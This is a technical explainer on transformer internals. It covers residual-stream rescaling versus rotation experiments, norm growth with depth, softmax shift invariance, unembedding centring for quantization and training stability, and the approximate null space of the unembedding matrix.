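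The loss in the table below is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. It was 4.107 before perturbation. Agreement accuracy is how often the model ranks a sentence whose verb agrees with its subject above one whose verb does not. It was 89.5% before perturbation, and guessing would give 50%.

| Displacement | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Ratio | Agreement accuracy, rescaling | Agreement accuracy, rotation |
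|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | – | – |

At small displacements, rotation raises the loss far more than rescaling does. But rescaling does more damage to agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4 percentage points at displacement 5, compared with 1.6 for rotation.

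The shrinking ratio at large displacements is weak evidence about the effect of scale. After the largest rotations the loss is about 11.9, worse than the 10.8 or so from a uniform guess among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, so little of the prediction is left to damage. The largest rescalings also change more than the state's length. Vardhan and Teja require the displacement to be smaller than that length and say that this always holds, but shortening a state of length 15 by 20 reverses its direction, and normalization does not undo this reversal.

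The evidence is also limited. It comes from an unreviewed preprint that used five random seeds, with 281 Wikipedia sentences for the loss figures and 200 sentence pairs for the agreement figures. All the rotations were towards random directions, so rotations towards directions that the model uses might give different results.

### What the skip connection explains

Rescaling raises the loss by 0.700 at displacement 5, so normalization does not fully cancel it. The $\epsilon$ in the normalization is far too small to be responsible, since the mean squared entry of a state of length 15 is about 0.22. Rescaling should do some damage because the skip connection carries the rescaled state forward, and later layers' writes then turn the change of length into a change of direction. Small rotations should do more damage, because they change what the very next layer reads.

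Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to a state of length 10. Lengthening the state by 0.5 beforehand turns the sum by about half a degree. Rotating the state by the same distance turns the sum by nearly 3 degrees, even if the layer still adds the same vector.

The measured distances between the perturbed and original states fit this account well. At displacement 5, eight random steps of that length, outward or inward along the same line, would leave a state about 11 away from where it started on average if the layers did not react. Vardhan and Teja measured 12.7 at layer 15. Eight rotations in unrelated directions would leave it about 14 away, but the measured distance was 35.9. By this rough calculation, the layers hardly react to the rescalings at first and strongly amplify the rotations.

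The perturbations stop after layer 15, but both distances keep growing. By the last layer they have roughly tripled, to 38.9 for rescaling and 123.8 for rotation. If the later layers had not responded to the rescaling, the skip connections would have carried its distance of 12.7 through unchanged. The rescaling seems to have become a difference in direction by layer 15.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Vardhan and Teja reran the perturbed model but gave layers 8 to 15 the LayerNorm outputs from an undisturbed run. This recovered 29.9% of the loss from rescaling and 13.7% of the loss from rotation. They take this as evidence that magnitude acts partly through LayerNorm. The remaining 70% or so of the rescaling loss is more informative. Given clean inputs, those layers write what they normally would, so the remaining damage must come from the perturbed stream that the skip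 connections carry past them.

The skip connection does not explain the agreement results. Random rotations might hurt the loss by disturbing the logits of thousands of tokens, while barely changing the gap between two forms of one verb. That would explain why rotation does so little harm to agreement, but it would leave the large harm from rescaling unexplained. Vardhan and Teja suggest that a state's length encodes its word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. However, they found a correlation of 0.142, which accounts for only 2% of the variation in length, and no layer has direct access to the length.

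The results for other models are even harder to explain. At displacement 2, rotation did 56.8 times as much damage to the loss as rescaling in Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 times as much in OPT-1.3B, both of which use LayerNorm. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja think the type of normalization probably explains the difference, but RMSNorm ignores scale just as LayerNorm does, and the skip connections work the same way. A simpler possibility is that TinyLlama's states are much shorter than Pythia's, so the same displacement can shrink a state to zero or reverse its direction. Expressing the displacement as a fraction of each state's length would test this.

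The published averages combine the results of lengthening and shortening the activation. Reporting them separately would be a sharper test of the skip-connection explanation. If that explanation is right, lengthening should move the prediction towards the logit lens readout at that layer, and shortening should give too much weight to what later layers add.

### How the stream grows with depth

Rescaling the residual stream at a middle layer changes the prediction more when the later layers add a lot relative to the stream's current norm. In most pre-norm models the later layers add a lot, since the norm grows considerably with depth.

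The simplest estimate assumes that every write has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others. Squared lengths then add up, so the stream has length $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ writes. Under these assumptions, the second write turns the stream by 45 degrees and the 101st by less than 6. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same pattern for pre-norm models, with variance proportional to depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) concludes that a late layer must write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite what is already there.

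In trained models, the residual stream often grows faster than this. The 2023 blog post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, which makes the stream nearly five times longer. The writes between those layers must therefore add up to at least 3.9 times the length of the state at layer 5. Doubling that state would substantially change the balance between it and the later writes. Doubling the state near the end of the network would change the balance less, because little remains to be written.

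The post traces much of the growth to the weights. The attention layers' value and output matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. Given random normalized vectors as input, the MLP layers also produced outputs that grew with depth between layers 30 and 43. The post's preferred explanation is that a layer cannot easily erase old content, because it would have to subtract exactly the right amount without information about the scale. Writing new content 4.5% larger is easier, and gradually reduces the old content's share of the total. This is a guess about why training produces the growth, and in some EleutherAI models the length falls over part of the network.

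Many researchers worry that the growth of the residual stream makes late layers ineffective. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that adding all outputs with equal weight progressively dilutes each layer's contribution. They instead let each layer set its own weights for combining earlier outputs, and report better results on every task they tested with a 48-billion-parameter model. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which deeper models had larger variance at the last layer and used their layers less effectively.

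But growth causes dilution only if the writes grow more slowly than the stream. When the stream grows by a steady 4.5% per layer, the writes grow in proportion and can keep turning it by similar angles. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds roughly equal changes of angle across most layers of language models. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, Csordás and colleagues found that the writes grow more slowly than the stream. Their size relative to the stream is steady in the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers.

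Remedies for growth differ in whether they change this balance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing the accumulated stream by the square root of the number of writes. This shrinks old and new content together, so by the result in *u-μP* it leaves the network's function unchanged, apart from $\epsilon$ and rounding. It can prevent numerical problems but cannot give late layers more weight. LayerNorm Scaling divides each layer's normalized input by the square root of the layer's depth, which does change the balance. It was meant to make late layers more useful, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no such improvement on three measures of depth use.

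A write that is small compared with the residual stream can still be important. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, later layers' computations changed little, but the prediction for the current token got worse by about as much as when they skipped earlier layers.

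## Constant logit shifts and the softmax

Two logit vectors give the same probabilities after the softmax if and only if they differ by the same constant for every token. The softmax therefore discards only the overall level of the logits. No later layer can use that level, because the softmax is the last step between the final hidden state and the prediction.

### Shifting and scaling

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^c$, and this factor cancels:

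$$\frac{e^{z_t+c}}{\sum_s e^{z_s+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_t}}{e^c\sum_s e^{z_s}} = p_t.$$

To prove the converse, write $Z = \sum_s e^{z_s}$ and take logarithms, which gives $\log p_t = z_t - \log Z$. If a second logit vector $z'$ has the same probabilities, then $z'_t - \log Z' = z_t - \log Z$ for every token, and therefore

$$z'_t - z_t = \log Z' - \log Z.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the token, so all the logits differ by the same number.

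Multiplying the logits by a positive constant $a$, unlike adding a constant, can change the probabilities. The ratio of two probabilities, $p_t/p_s = e^{z_t - z_s}$, depends only on the gap between the two logits. A shift preserves every gap, but scaling by $a$ multiplies every gap by $a$ and so raises every ratio to the power $a$. The model becomes more confident when $a > 1$ and less confident when $a < 1$, while the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The table shows this for the toy model's logits.

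| Change to the logits | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68, 0.89, −0.89 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 |
| Subtract 1.79 | 0.89, −0.89, −2.68 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 |
| Double | 5.37, 1.79, −1.79 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 |
| Halve | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 | 0.63, 0.26, 0.11 |

The final normalization cancels a rescaling of the state before the unembedding computes the logits. A factor applied afterwards, such as the temperature that controls how randomly a model samples text, directly changes the gaps between logits.

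The logit level that the softmax discards can still carry information about the input. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from an image classifier's logits. Adding the same number to every logit cannot change the classifier's probabilities, but it did change the reconstructions. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, this shift mainly affected the reconstructions' contrast and sharpness. Brightening or darkening a photograph also shifted that classifier's logits systematically. The training loss does not explain this link, because it does not depend on the level of the logits. Someone who trains a probe on raw logits could therefore find information that does not affect the prediction.

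### Which changes to the hidden state disappear

Let $n$ be the normalized final state, so that the logits are $W_U n$. Adding a vector $d$ to $n$ adds $W_U d$ to the logits. By the result above, the prediction stays the same exactly when all entries of $W_U d$ are equal.

The centred unembedding turns this into a statement about a null space. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the rows of $W_U$, and subtract it from every row:

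$$\widetilde W_U = W_U - \mathbf{1}\bar w^\top.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ has one entry per token, so it is a different vector from the uniform direction of the residual stream, which has one entry per coordinate of the state. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, uses the same matrix and shows that replacing $W_U$ with it preserves every probability. For a change $d$,

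$$\widetilde W_U d = W_U d - (\bar w\cdot d)\,\mathbf{1}.$$

The number $\bar w\cdot d$ is the average change in the logits. Subtracting it from each logit's change gives $\widetilde W_U d$, which is zero exactly when all the logits change equally. So $d$ leaves the softmax output unchanged exactly when it lies in the null space of $\widetilde W_U$.

For example, suppose the toy state $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ changes to $(1, 3, -3, -1)$. The distance between the two states is 4, almost the length of $x$. They have the same mean and standard deviation, so the final normalization divides both by $\sqrt5$. The dot products with the three unembedding rows fall from 6, 2 and −2 to 2, −2 and −6. Each logit therefore falls by $4/\sqrt5 \approx 1.79$, and the probabilities stay the same.

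The centred unembedding shows why. The average of the three rows is $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, which happens to be the row of token B. Subtracting it gives

- A: $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$
- B: $(0, 0, 0, 0)$
- C: $(-0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$

Both states have centred logits of 1.79, 0 and −1.79.

The condition applies to the change in the normalized state. If we stop halfway, at $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, the dot products have again all fallen by the same amount, but the standard deviation has dropped from 2.24 to 2. Normalization divides by this smaller number, which widens the gaps between the logits and raises the probability of A from 0.84 to 0.87.

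### At most one extra dimension

Every vector in the null space of $W_U$ is also in the null space of the centred matrix $\widetilde W_U$, because a change of zero in every logit is a constant change. Centring adds at most one dimension to the null space. Suppose $d_1$ raises every logit by $c_1$ and $d_2$ raises every logit by $c_2$, with both constants nonzero. Then $c_2 d_1 - c_1 d_2$ raises every logit by $c_2c_1 - c_1c_2 = 0$, so it is in the null space of $W_U$. Therefore $d_2$ is a multiple of $d_1$ plus a vector in the null space of $W_U$.

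The extra dimension exists only if some $d$ solves $W_U d = \mathbf{1}$, which means the all-ones vector lies in the column space of $W_U$. The toy model has such a direction, since $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ has a dot product of 2 with all three rows. In GPT-2 Small, one vector of 768 numbers would have to satisfy 50,257 equations, one for each token. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that these equations have a common solution, so a trained model will usually have no such direction. The number of dimensions that $W_U$ discards on its own depends on its rank.

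In practice, the softmax rarely removes a direction's whole effect. It cancels only the part of the logit change that all tokens share, though this can be most of the change. If a change raises all 50,257 logits by 1 and raises one of them by a further 1, the squared length of the logit change is 50,260. Subtracting the average leaves a squared length of about 1, and only this remainder can affect the prediction. The logit distance is the squared length of the change in the centred logits, and it counts every token equally. Comparing two logit vectors without centring them may mostly measure the difference between their averages.

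Changes shared by all the logits arise easily in trained models. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, point out that the average logit is the dot product of the average unembedding row with the state. They cite earlier work that found that the rows cluster around a point well away from the origin. Any change to the state along the average row therefore raises or lowers the overall level of the logits.

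### Equivalent unembeddings that differ after rounding

Subtracting the same vector from every row of the unembedding leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A trained model is therefore one of many equivalent models, and the choice among them matters when the weights are rounded.

Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, use this freedom to compress models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, here four instead of the usual sixteen. Before quantizing, they replace the unembedding with

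$$W_t = W_U - t\,\mathbf{1}\bar w^\top,$$

where $t = 0$ is the original matrix and $t = 1$ the centred one. They try 14 values of $t$ between −2 and 8 and keep the one that best preserves the original model's predictions on a set of validation articles. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal.

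Before rounding, the shifted matrices matched the original predictions to within a KL divergence of about $10^{-9}$, which is numerical noise. After rounding to four bits, they behaved very differently. The table gives the KL divergence from the unrounded model on test articles, with plain rounding to the nearest level.

| Model | No shift | Centred ($t=1$) | Chosen shift | Chosen $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
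| Phi-4-mini | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 4 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 6 |
| XGLM-1.7B | 2.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |

A shift that has no effect on predictions can still affect rounding. The method of Kadav and colleagues rounds weights in groups. The largest weight in each group sets the step size, and the four-bit code allows whole multiples of the step from −7 to 7. Suppose that two tokens have the rows $(7, 0.3)$ and $(7, -0.4)$. The shared entry 7 doesn't affect any prediction, but it sets the step to 1, so both rows round to $(7, 0)$ and the tokens become indistinguishable. Centring the rows first gives $(0, 0.35)$ and $(0, -0.35)$. The step is then 0.05, and rounding leaves both rows unchanged.

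This explains why removing the shared part can help, but not why Phi-4-mini does best when the subtraction overshoots to $t = 4$. Centring gives the rows their smallest total squared length, and on Phi-4-mini it also gave the smallest total logit error. The chosen shift increased that error, even after Kadav and colleagues removed the part common to all tokens, but it moved the error from likely tokens to unlikely ones, where it harms the prediction less.

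The gains vary between models. Gemma 3 loses little to four-bit rounding, and the shift only reduced its divergence from 0.049 to 0.046. For Qwen3.5, centring made the rounded model worse on text from two other collections, while a shift in the opposite direction helped. The best shift also depends on the text. A shift chosen on English articles raised the rounded BLOOM model's divergence on Arabic sentences from 0.52 to 0.88. The unrounded versions give the same probabilities for every input, so these differences come entirely from the rounding errors, which depend on the states the text produces.

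### Soft-capping and the z-loss

Some models apply another function to the logits before the softmax. Gemma 2 uses soft-capping, which Stollenwerk and colleagues give as

$$z_t \leftarrow c\,\tanh(z_t/c),$$

with $c = 30$ by default. The function hardly alters small logits and keeps large ones between −30 and 30. Since it compresses large values more than small ones, a constant added beforehand no longer stays constant.

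If the only two tokens have logits 10 and 8, soft-capping turns these into 9.65 and 7.82, and the first token has a probability of 0.86. Adding 30 to both original logits gives 40 and 38, which soft-capping turns into 26.1 and 25.6. The gap shrinks from 1.83 to 0.52, and the probability falls to 0.63. In a model with soft-capping, raising all logits equally therefore lowers confidence if they are already large and positive. The softmax is still shift-invariant, but the constant must be added after capping to leave the probabilities unchanged.

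Gemma 4 also caps its logits, which makes a constant shift uneven. Kadav and colleagues still quantize the shifted matrix for this model, but they add the missing constant $t(\bar w\cdot n)$ back to every logit before the cap, which takes one extra dot product per prediction. A temperature or a fixed bias on each logit needs no such correction, because the shift stays equal across logits.

The z-loss makes the level visible during training only. It is a penalty that developers add to the usual training loss to keep logits from growing too large, and Google used it for PaLM. In its common form it is

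$$\mathcal L_z = \lambda\,(\log Z)^2,$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of the logits and $\lambda$ is typically $10^{-4}$. Adding $a$ to every logit adds $a$ to $\log Z$. As Kim shows, the penalty therefore depends on the shift, while cross-entropy, the usual loss, does not. In the toy model, $\log Z$ is 2.86 for the state $x$ and 1.07 for $(1, 3, -3, -1)$. The two states make the same prediction, but the second has about one seventh of the penalty.

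Cross-entropy and the z-loss also have different gradients. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Both $p$ and $y$ sum to 1, so the entries of the gradient sum to zero and cross-entropy never pushes the overall level of the logits up or down. The z-loss has the gradient $2\lambda\log Z\,p$, whose entries sum to $2\lambda\log Z$, so it pushes the level towards the point where $\log Z$ is zero. The average logit is not zero at that point. If all 50,257 logits were equal, for example, each would be about −10.8. The penalty can change which weights training finds, but it isn't part of the finished model, where adding a constant to every logit still leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

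### Drift in the level during training

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, so the gradients of the unembedding rows sum to zero and plain gradient descent doesn't change the average row. But most developers train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. These estimates differ between common and rare tokens, so the updates no longer sum to zero. The average row can then drift steadily, and the average logit with it.

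*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) shows that the drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because it changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients that reach the rest of the network. This analysis leaves out weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step and depends on the length of the rows.

Real training runs round their numbers, commonly to bfloat16 (BF16). This format keeps about eight binary digits, so between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work with one logit of 128.5 and ten logits of 128. The correct probability of the first token is 0.142. If rounding turns 128.5 into 128, all eleven tokens get the same probability, 0.091. Subtracting 128 from every logit before rounding would avoid the error, because BF16 represents 0.5 and 0 exactly.

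Chen and colleagues tested whether such errors can ruin a training run. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size, at a very high learning rate. The runs differed in the precision of the unembedding. Those that used BF16 throughout failed first. Their loss rose late in training and never recovered. Runs that stored the weights in 32-bit precision (FP32) but computed in BF16 failed later. All five runs with the unembedding fully in FP32 stayed stable.

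The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, so growth alone was not enough to cause the failures. In the BF16 runs, the rounding error of the logits rose by orders of magnitude before each failure. Both findings are good evidence that precision matters in this setup, but the models were small and the learning rates deliberately extreme. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over fully to large models under ordinary conditions.

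Output-embedding centring removes the drift directly. In the simplest version, Stollenwerk and colleagues subtract the average unembedding row from every row after each training step, which keeps the average logit at zero. Their other version adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the average row. They trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss rose above its best value, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest models, the average rise was 0.41 with no remedy, 0.11 with the z-loss, 0.07 with soft-capping and 0.06 with centring. They consider centring and soft-capping equally good, and both better than the z-loss.

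In exact arithmetic, centring leaves the probabilities and gradients unchanged, as argued above, so a run with centring should go exactly like one without it. The measured benefit must therefore come from the computer's limited precision. The experiments of Chen and colleagues support this explanation, since both centring and the z-loss kept the rounding error bounded in their small BF16 models. In larger models with 404 million parameters, however, runs that combined Adam with either remedy still failed at the highest learning rate.

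The argument also requires the unembedding matrix to be separate from the token embedding matrix. Many models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for both. Centring this shared matrix also subtracts a vector from every token's initial residual stream, which can change what the layers compute. Stollenwerk and colleagues found similar gains in stability for such models, but centring is not an exact symmetry in them. To shift the output without affecting the input, one has to keep two separate copies of the matrix, as Kadav and colleagues do.

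### Shift invariance in attention

Attention contains a softmax too, which turns one query's scores on all the keys into weights that sum to 1. With $x_i$ and $x_j$ as the normalized states at two positions, the unscaled score of query $i$ on key $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = q_i\cdot k_j, \qquad q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j + b_K.$$

Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, writes the scores in this form, with separate biases for queries and keys. The head then divides the scores by the square root of the key dimension, which doesn't affect the argument.

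The softmax works on one query at a time, so the attention weights stay the same if all of one query's scores rise by the same amount. The amount can differ from query to query. Multiplying out the key gives

$$s_{ij} = q_i\cdot W_K x_j + q_i\cdot b_K.$$

The last term depends on the query but not on the key's position $j$, so it adds the same number to all of that query's scores, and the softmax removes it. The key bias $b_K$ is therefore redundant, and setting it to zero or any other value does not change the head's output. Its gradient is also zero in exact arithmetic, so the training data has no influence on it. The query bias is not redundant, because its contribution $b_Q\cdot W_K x_j$ varies from key to key.

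Rotary position encoding changes this result. It tells a head how far apart two tokens are by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. In practice, it splits the vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair at its own rate. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = (R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i\cdot R_{j-i}\,k_j.$$

The key bias now contributes $q_i\cdot R_{j-i}\,b_K$, which depends on the distance between the two positions. This term is no longer the same for all keys, so the softmax cannot remove it.

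Suppose a head has two-dimensional vectors and rotates queries and keys by 60 degrees per position. Let the query be $(1, 0)$ and the key bias $(1, 0)$, and let the three keys at distances 0, 1 and 2 be zero apart from the bias. Without rotation, the bias adds 1 to each score, and all three positions get a weight of one third. With rotation, it adds the cosines of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, which are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. If the scores are not divided by the square root of the dimension, the weights are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The bias therefore gives nearby tokens more weight, whatever those tokens are. For pairs of coordinates that rotate very slowly, the angle hardly changes over a short text, and the bias remains nearly redundant.

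It matters whether a vector is added to the keys before or after the rotation. A vector added to every key before the rotation ends up pointing in a different direction at each position. Adding the same vector to every key after the rotation again changes all of a query's scores equally and has no effect. SageAttention, a method for running attention in low precision, uses this kind of invariance. According to Kadav and colleagues, it subtracts the average key from all keys before rounding them.

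## The null space of the unembedding matrix, exact and approximate

A direction is in the null space of the unembedding if moving the normalized state along it changes no logit. In GPT-2 Small, such a direction must be orthogonal to the rows of all 50,257 tokens. This gives 50,257 equations in 768 unknowns, which have a nonzero solution only if the matrix's 768 columns are linearly dependent. For a matrix of random numbers this has probability zero, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues consider it very unlikely in trained models too (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). A typical unembedding therefore has full column rank, so its null space contains only the zero vector.

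Interpretability researchers nevertheless speak of the unembedding's null space, meaning directions the matrix shrinks so much that researchers treat their effect on the logits as zero. The size of this effective null space depends on how small an effect counts as zero.

### What a singular value measures

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into independent channels:

$$W_U = \sigma_1 a_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 a_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_d a_d v_d^\top.$$

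The singular values $\sigma_i$ are never negative and are ordered by convention from largest to smallest. The singular directions $v_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors in the space of states, and the $a_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors with one entry per token. A step of length 1 along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\sigma_i a_i$, which has length $\sigma_i$. If $\sigma_i$ is zero, $v_i$ is in the exact null space.

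The toy model is small enough to decompose by hand.

| Singular direction | Singular value | Change in the logits of A, B, C for a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1.73 | +1, +1, +1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 1.41 | +1, 0, −1 |
| (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The toy model must have an exact null space because it has fewer tokens than state entries, whereas a real model has more. As its first line shows, the direction that the matrix stretches most has no effect on the prediction, because it raises all logits equally. Centring the unembedding reduces this direction's singular value to zero and leaves the second direction's at 1.41. The centred matrix is therefore the right one to decompose when studying the prediction. Its $\sigma_i^2$ is the logit distance of a unit step along $v_i$.

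### Measured spectra

A matrix's spectrum is the list of its singular values. Stolfo and colleagues found that the spectrum of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drops sharply to near zero around the 755th of its 768 values. They call this striking because this reduces the model's capacity to represent predictions.

Carlini and colleagues found nearly the same break without looking at the weights. To learn the width of models that companies offer only as a service, they sent a model more random prompts than it could have dimensions and collected the logits. Each logit vector is the unembedding matrix times a hidden state, so the vectors span at most as many dimensions as the state has entries. Rounding errors keep the surplus singular values of the collected logits slightly above zero, so the method counts the values before the largest ratio between consecutive values. This count was within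 one of the true width for GPT-2 XL, two Pythia models and two LLaMA models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757, which they attribute to the model itself, saying its outputs effectively use only that many dimensions.

Other models have no such break in their singular values. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) reports that the unembedding of LLaMA-2 13B has one large singular value followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. The 7B and 70B versions look similar. The direction with the largest singular value mostly reflects token frequency. Cancedda did not centre the matrix, so part of this large value may also come from a shift common to all tokens.

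*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports an even more dominant first singular value in Gemma-2-2B, 409.66 compared with about 107 for the second. It lists only the twenty largest singular values, so it doesn't show whether the matrix has a null space.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of the smallest singular values. Xu decomposed the centred unembeddings of ten models with up to 8 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models from 2025. In every model, the singular values decline smoothly into the bottom band, the 5% of directions with the smallest values. The largest value in the band is within 0.3% of the next larger one.

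The values in the band are also far from zero. Their mean square is 0.31 to 0.41 of the average over all directions, so on average a change within the band has to be only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as a random change to move the logits equally far. Calling these directions a null space would be misleading.

Only the Qwen3 models have values near zero, three in the 1.7B model and two in the 8B model. Xu traces them to coordinates that the final normalization multiplies by a gain close to zero. These directions matter for comparing activations because the states vary a lot along them. When Xu replaced the bottom-band part of each state with its average, the near-zero directions accounted for 43% of the squared length of the change in Qwen3-8B and 38% in Qwen3-1.7B. Two states can therefore be far apart along directions that barely affect the logits, even though the approximate null space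 has only two or three dimensions.

### Null directions that preprocessing creates

Some near-zero singular values appear because the analyst folded LayerNorm's gain and mean subtraction into the unembedding matrix. Folding replaces each row $w_t$ with $P(g \odot w_t)$, whose entries sum to zero. Every row is then orthogonal to the uniform direction, so the folded matrix has an exact null direction even if the original had none. This null direction comes from LayerNorm's mean invariance, so listing it under both normalization and the unembedding counts the same loss twice.

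Centring the rows over the vocabulary can add one more null direction but usually adds none. Each of the two subtractions changes the matrix along only one direction, so it can add at most one near-zero singular value. Together they can explain at most two of the dozen or so near-zero singular values in GPT-2 Small.

Carlini and colleagues' result supports this, because they used the unmodified model's outputs and still found about eleven dimensions missing. Their count is accurate only to within one or two, so it is not precise enough to determine whether the mean subtraction accounts for one of the missing dimensions. In principle it need not, because LayerNorm's learned bias moves all the states off the plane through the origin, and the shifted states can span the full width again.

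Xu avoids the artificial direction by representing each Pythia state with one fewer coordinate than its width, which leaves the uniform direction out of the spectrum. Llama and Qwen3 use RMSNorm, so folding creates a null direction in them only if a gain entry is exactly zero.

Training must then account for most of the gap in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which favors storing information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout generally had smaller singular values, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

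### Choosing a cut-off

Because most spectra have no natural boundary, researchers choose one, and their choices differ.

| Source | Model | Rule | Directions set apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Largest ratio between neighbouring values | 11 of 768 (1.4%) |
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Fixed number | 12 of 768 (1.6%) |
| Stolfo and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B | About 1% of the width | 40 of 4,096 (1.0%) |
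| Cancedda | LLaMA-2 13B | Lowest 5% | 256 of 5,120 (5.0%) |
| Xu | Llama-3.1-8B | Lowest 5% | 205 of 4,096 (5.0%) |

The first two rules agree for GPT-2 Small because its singular value spectrum has a break. A 5% rule would select 38 directions in that model, but about 26 of them lie before the break, where the singular values are not close to zero.

If the unembedding matrix's singular values have no sharp drop, the choice of cut-off can decide whether a vector counts as "in the null space". Suppose a vector of width 4,096 has 30% of its squared length in the last 40 singular directions and another 50% in the 165 before them. The approximate null space contains 30% of the vector's squared length if it is defined as the last 1% of directions, and 80% if it is defined as the last 5%.

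The cut-off also changes how much of a neuron's output would lie in the effective null space by chance. Stolfo and colleagues measure this as the length of the output's projection onto that space divided by the output's total length. For a random vector, the ratio is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the number of directions in the space and $d$ is the model's width. In GPT-2 Small, that is about 0.13 with 12 directions and 0.22 with 38, so a ratio of 0.2 would be above chance with 12 directions but slightly below it with 38.

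Two studies that both use the lowest 5% of directions may still be using different subspaces, because they can modify the unembedding matrix differently before decomposing it. Cancedda folds in the normalization gain but does not centre the matrix, whereas Xu does both. *HARP* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, decomposes the unmodified matrix. It calls the top 95% of directions the semantic subspace and the rest the reasoning subspace, and its detector takes a state's projection onto the reasoning subspace as input.

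Omitting the gain has large consequences in the Qwen3 models. Xu measured how much of the normalized state's squared length lies in the 5% of directions that *HARP* sets apart, which have the smallest singular values. The average was 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, 47% in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B. These directions can thus contain most of the state's squared length, so their effect on the logits may not be small even though their singular values are.

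Cancedda calls the bottom 5% "dark" by analogy with dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. The analogy fits the band's role within the network, since some attention heads depend on these directions. But it is imperfect because the band also affects the logits directly, and Xu's main finding is that the band affects the prediction more than expected from its small logit distance.

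### Training settings and tied embeddings

One way to avoid a cut-off is to summarize the whole spectrum in a single number. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, use the effective rank. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the results $p_k$ add up to 1, and compute

$$\mathcal R = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

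A matrix with 755 equal singular values and 13 zeros has an effective rank of 755. But effective rank also falls when a single value is very large. If one of 768 values is 100 and the others are 1, the effective rank is only about 510, although no direction is close to the null space. LLaMA-2 and Gemma have dominant first singular values, so a low effective rank alone is poor evidence for a null space.

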